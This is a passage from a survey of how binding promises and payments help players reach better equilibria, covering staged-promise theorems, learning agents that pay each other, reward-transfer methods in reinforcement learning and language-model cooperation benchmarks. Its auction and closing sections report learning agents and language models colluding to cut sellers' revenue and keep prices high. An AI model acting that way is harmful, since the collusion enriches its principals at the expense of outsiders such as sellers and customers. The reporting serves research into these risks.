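| Player 1 chooses B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose A, although they would get 7 in total if both chose B. Player 1 could make both choosing B an equilibrium by promising to pay player 2 just 1 if that happens. But player 2 would then get −2, which is less than the 0 it got before the offer.

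### Small promises and unanimous consent

One remedy is to let the players vote on all promises before they play, and to cancel every promise if anyone objects. In the example above, player 2 could then reject anything less than a fair payment. Geffner and colleagues consider such a vote unrealistic in most settings, because it would let players cancel binding contracts made by others. They propose a procedure with smaller steps:

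1. Each player promises payments that depend on the outcome of the game. It can promise them to other players or promise to destroy the money. In each round, a player's promises for any one outcome can't exceed a cap δ.
2. The promises become public and binding.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. If all agree, they return to step 1. Otherwise, they play the game with the promises made so far.

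In the example with A and B, let the cap be 1. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises another 1 to player 2 if both choose B:

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's payoff if both choose B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Player 2's payoff if both choose B | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

They then stop and both choose B, for payoffs of 4 and 3. Player 1 would prefer to stop earlier, for instance after round 4, when it would still get 6. But under the plan, if anyone departs from it, both players choose A and get 0. This threat is credible because A is the best response to A. A player who chooses B alone loses 2, and the cap prevents a surprise promise in a single round from offsetting this loss.

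The general theorem needs the same kind of safety margin. It starts from a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, of a finite game. A pure equilibrium is non-degenerate if every player would strictly lose by switching alone. In a mixed equilibrium, the strategies a player doesn't use must be strictly worse, and the equations that make players indifferent between the strategies they do use must have a solution that shifts only slightly when payoffs change slightly. Let x_1, …, x_n be any payoffs that add up to the highest possible welfare and give every player more than the starting equilibrium does. Geffner and colleagues prove that, for some cap δ > 0, the staged procedure has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly these payoffs. "Subgame-perfect" means that the players' plans remain best responses after every possible history, so nobody relies on a threat that would be irrational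 to carry out.

The theorem applies to the four firms, because each would strictly lose if it left its own format while the others kept theirs. They can reach any division of the 71 that gives each of them more than 11. The theorem doesn't apply to the location game when each of the ten firms starts in its own favourite place, because a firm that moves to join another neither gains nor loses.

Without a safety margin, even a tiny promise can leave one player much worse off. Geffner and colleagues describe a game in which two players get 5 each at an equilibrium and could get 6 each elsewhere, but player 1 would lose nothing by switching alone from the equilibrium to a strategy B. Player 1 can promise to destroy a tiny amount of its own payoff at the equilibrium and to pay player 2 a tiny amount in one other outcome. Player 1 then gains by switching from the equilibrium to B. The players end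 up in an outcome that gives player 1 at least 9 and player 2 only 2, and player 2 can't prevent it with promises of its own. If the equilibrium gave each of them 5.5 instead of 5, a sufficiently small cap on promises would prevent this.

The theorem shows that good agreements can hold, but not that players will find one. They may disagree about how to divide the gain, since every division that satisfies the conditions is possible. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default, such as equal shares, and point out that any player can end the promises after the first round, so new bad equilibria can't be much worse than the original ones. The threat may be harder to sustain in practice. If someone stops the A-and-B procedure after round 4, both players choosing B would give them 6 and 1. To punish the early stop, they would have to pass up that outcome, even though it is better for both than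 the punishment.

The procedure can also be slow. The upper bound on the number of rounds is proportional to the number of players, the largest payoff and the largest number of strategies, and inversely proportional to the cap, so halving the cap doubles the bound. Geffner and colleagues don't give an explicit formula for a sufficient cap.

Players who can't pay each other may still reach a better outcome by promising to destroy part of their own payoffs. Suppose two players would each get 4 by cooperating, but either could get 6 by betraying the other. Each can promise, in small steps, to destroy part of its payoff from betrayal until that payoff is also 4. Neither player betrays the other in the end, so both still get 4. The theorem for this case covers only outcomes that are better for everyone than the starting equilibrium. (Its wording omits the non-degeneracy condition, but the game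 with payoffs of 5 and 6 shows that the condition is necessary.) Destroying payoffs therefore doesn't help the four firms, since firms 3 and 4 get 11 from staying apart and only 10 from sharing firm 2's format.

*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) turns the same idea into a single contract for prisoner's dilemmas. Two suspects each face one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets ten years. They sign a contract under which anyone who confesses serves an extra six years. Staying silent is then dominant, since it means one year instead of six if the other suspect stays silent, and ten instead of eleven if the other confesses. Signing is also dominant if the contract takes effect only when everyone signs. Fligler also gives conditions under which such contracts deter groups of players from jointly betraying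 the rest.

### Payments between learning agents

Much of this bargaining could soon take place between software agents. Online advertisers already use automated agents to bid in enormous numbers of auctions. Kolumbus and colleagues ask what happens if users allow such agents to pay each other. Each user first chooses a policy that sets how much its agent will pay every other agent in each possible outcome. The agents, which are no-regret learners, then play the game repeatedly, taking the payments into account as they learn.

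In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, both agents learn to defect and each user gets 1/3 per round. User 1 can instead pay the other agent slightly more than 1/3 whenever it cooperates. The other agent then learns to cooperate while user 1's agent keeps defecting, so user 1 gets about 5/3 and user 2 about 1/3. This raises total welfare from 2/3 to about 2. If user 2 pays instead, total welfare rises only to 1. Payments raise total welfare in both cases, but the user who pays brings about the outcome that is best for that user.

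Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if no user gains by introducing payments when nobody else uses them, and they find that many games are not stable. If the optimum is a Nash equilibrium but the agents settle on something worse, at least one user profits from paying to move them to the optimum. The cost per round shrinks to zero, as it does when an outside planner steers learners to an equilibrium. In the location game, for example, if ten learning agents each stay in their own favourite place, any user would gain by using promises to bring them together. If the optimum isn't an equilibrium, the payments have to continue, and the earlier formula determines whether they are worthwhile.

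With two users, neither can end up worse off in an equilibrium of the payment game than without payments. A user who would be worse off can stop paying and return everything it receives. The agents then face the original game, and the user gets its original payoff. This argument fails for three or more users, because a user can't cancel payments that two others make to each other.

### Auctions and collusion

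Payments between bidders can also reduce a seller's revenue in an auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the bidder who values the item most promises to pay a tiny amount to every rival who bids zero, as long as it bids its own true value. If it ever bids anything else, it owes the rivals a huge sum. This penalty works like the promise of 20 in Chicken, because it convinces the rivals that they can't win at a profitable price. They learn to bid zero and collect the tiny payments, and after this learning phase the winner pays the seller nothing. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this is an approximate equilibrium for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ.

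In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 values it at 0.5. Without payments, common types of learning agents settle on a price of about 0.5, and bidder 1 wins. If only bidder 1 makes payments and it pays only for bids of zero, its best offer is 0.25 each time bidder 2 bids zero. The formulas of Kolumbus and colleagues then give these averages per round:

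| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Seller | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The seller loses four fifths of its revenue. The total also falls, because bidder 2 now wins about 18% of the auctions even though it values the item less. In simulations of 100,000 auctions with these values, learning agents bid almost exactly as the theory predicts. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that with two bidders, every equilibrium of the payment game makes both bidders better off and reduces the seller's revenue.

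Whether payments between players are desirable therefore depends on who counts as a player. In both auctions, the bidders' social welfare rises, but mostly at the expense of someone outside their agreement. Competition law limits such payments between firms. Kolumbus and colleagues warn that it is less clear how to regulate agents that can spend money on their own. In some blockchain markets, trading bots already pay to have their transactions processed first, which can help them manipulate prices.

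### Agents that learn to reward each other

Researchers have built similar payments into reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents agree to binding transfers of reward before they act. If the agents can observe everything that happens and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. Geffner and colleagues prove only that some equilibria are socially optimal, but their procedure doesn't require every player to approve each promise.

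Even simple transfers can help. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates an agent whose fastest way of working causes pollution that harms a second party. When the agent learns only from its own rewards, it nearly always chooses the fast method and pollution builds up. When the second party offers it payments, average welfare rises significantly.

Getting agents to learn the right size of payment themselves is harder. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while its victim gets −3. In an earlier method called MATE, agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value, which has to be at least 1 in this game. If all payoffs become ten times larger, the tokens need to be worth at least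 10. Another method, LIO, lets each agent learn what to pay the others for their actions. It leads to cooperation with the original payoffs but fails after such a change, because the payments it learns depend on the size of the rewards.

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method that bases payments on differences between rewards instead of using fixed amounts. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average and sends back the difference, and both agents adjust the rewards they learn from accordingly. Suppose a lone defector reports 0 to a victim whose average is −3. The victim sends back −3, and the two in effect swap payoffs, so the defector learns as if it had received −3 and the victim as if it had received 0. Against a cooperator, an agent now gets −1 for cooperating and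 −3 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so cooperating is better in both cases. If all rewards become ten times larger, so do the differences, and the incentives stay the same.

In tests on more complex games with changing rewards, DRIVE maintained cooperation where the earlier methods failed. Altmann and colleagues note that their proof concerns incentives and doesn't guarantee that learning agents will converge. The method also relies on agents following its rules, because a selfish agent could avoid the penalty for defecting by never reporting its reward.

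### Language models that write their own contracts

Language models can negotiate in ordinary language, so they don't need a payment rule built in. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting them to cooperate in four social dilemmas, which are games where selfish choices make everyone worse off: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player common project, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points.

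Under the contract mechanism, each model proposes payments between players that depend on their actions. The models vote on the proposals, and each player then decides whether to accept the winning contract before playing. With mediation, the models propose and vote on mediators instead. A mediator is a published plan that chooses actions for every player who delegates to it. With repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds. With reputation, players meet new partners each round and can see how those partners have behaved.

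Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. They also simulated evolution over 1,000 steps, in which models with higher payoffs become more common:

| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after evolution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
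| Reputation, partners' own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection removes the few cooperative players. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favours models that cooperate with each other and avoid exploitation, so almost all the remaining losses disappear. The advantage of contracts in the first column is less certain than it looks, because the researchers ran each combination of game, mechanism and models only three times. They report margins of ±0.04 for contracts, ±0.08 for mediation and ±0.14 for repetition. The gap between these three and no mechanism is far larger than the margins.

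Contracts also redistribute payoffs. The version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. So a high average payoff doesn't mean that every user of these models would be satisfied.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, where the best outcome is already an equilibrium and needs no permanent payments. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve it for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the two weakest models in the study. The researchers suspect that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. The models only have to trust each other to hunt the stag, but with contracts they also have to propose, compare and accept one. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may cope better.

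The quality of the contracts depended on the game. In the common project, 94% of the proposals would have made cooperation at least weakly dominant. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, the success rate was 83% for Claude and between 50% and 67% for the other models. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests models of various sizes, also finds that language models do poorly in asymmetric settings when they bargain over their own contracts. This weakness matters for coordination games because unequal sharing often makes payments necessary.

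An agent that pays others has less money for other purposes. Most comparisons of mechanisms leave this out, but *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) includes it in FRAIL, a simulated financial setting where agents compensate each other from balance sheets they might need later to survive a crisis. In FRAIL, commitments without payments instead change which resources remain exposed to later actions.

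Some models cooperate without payments if their instructions encourage it. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. When two agents each value the whole resource at 2 and consider only the current round, each bids 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.5. In one version, the prompt described a game of ten rounds, pointed out that lower bids would help everyone, and suggested matching low bids and punishing high ones. The agents then reduced their bids together. If both bid 0.1, for example, each makes a profit of 0.9. When agents could see only the total of all bids, they did not get close to the best joint outcome.

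The resource's owner would see these low bids as collusion, since they cut its revenue from 1 to 0.2. Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms for cooperation carry the same risk when the agents disregard other people's interests. In simulated markets, language models also keep prices high without payments or explicit agreements. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that pairing a larger model with a smaller one can strengthen collusion, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise finds that mixing different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. However, agents in the first study changed their pricing when they were told to avoid collusion, without being told how. Earlier pricing algorithms, which learned only from profits, could not respond to such an instruction.
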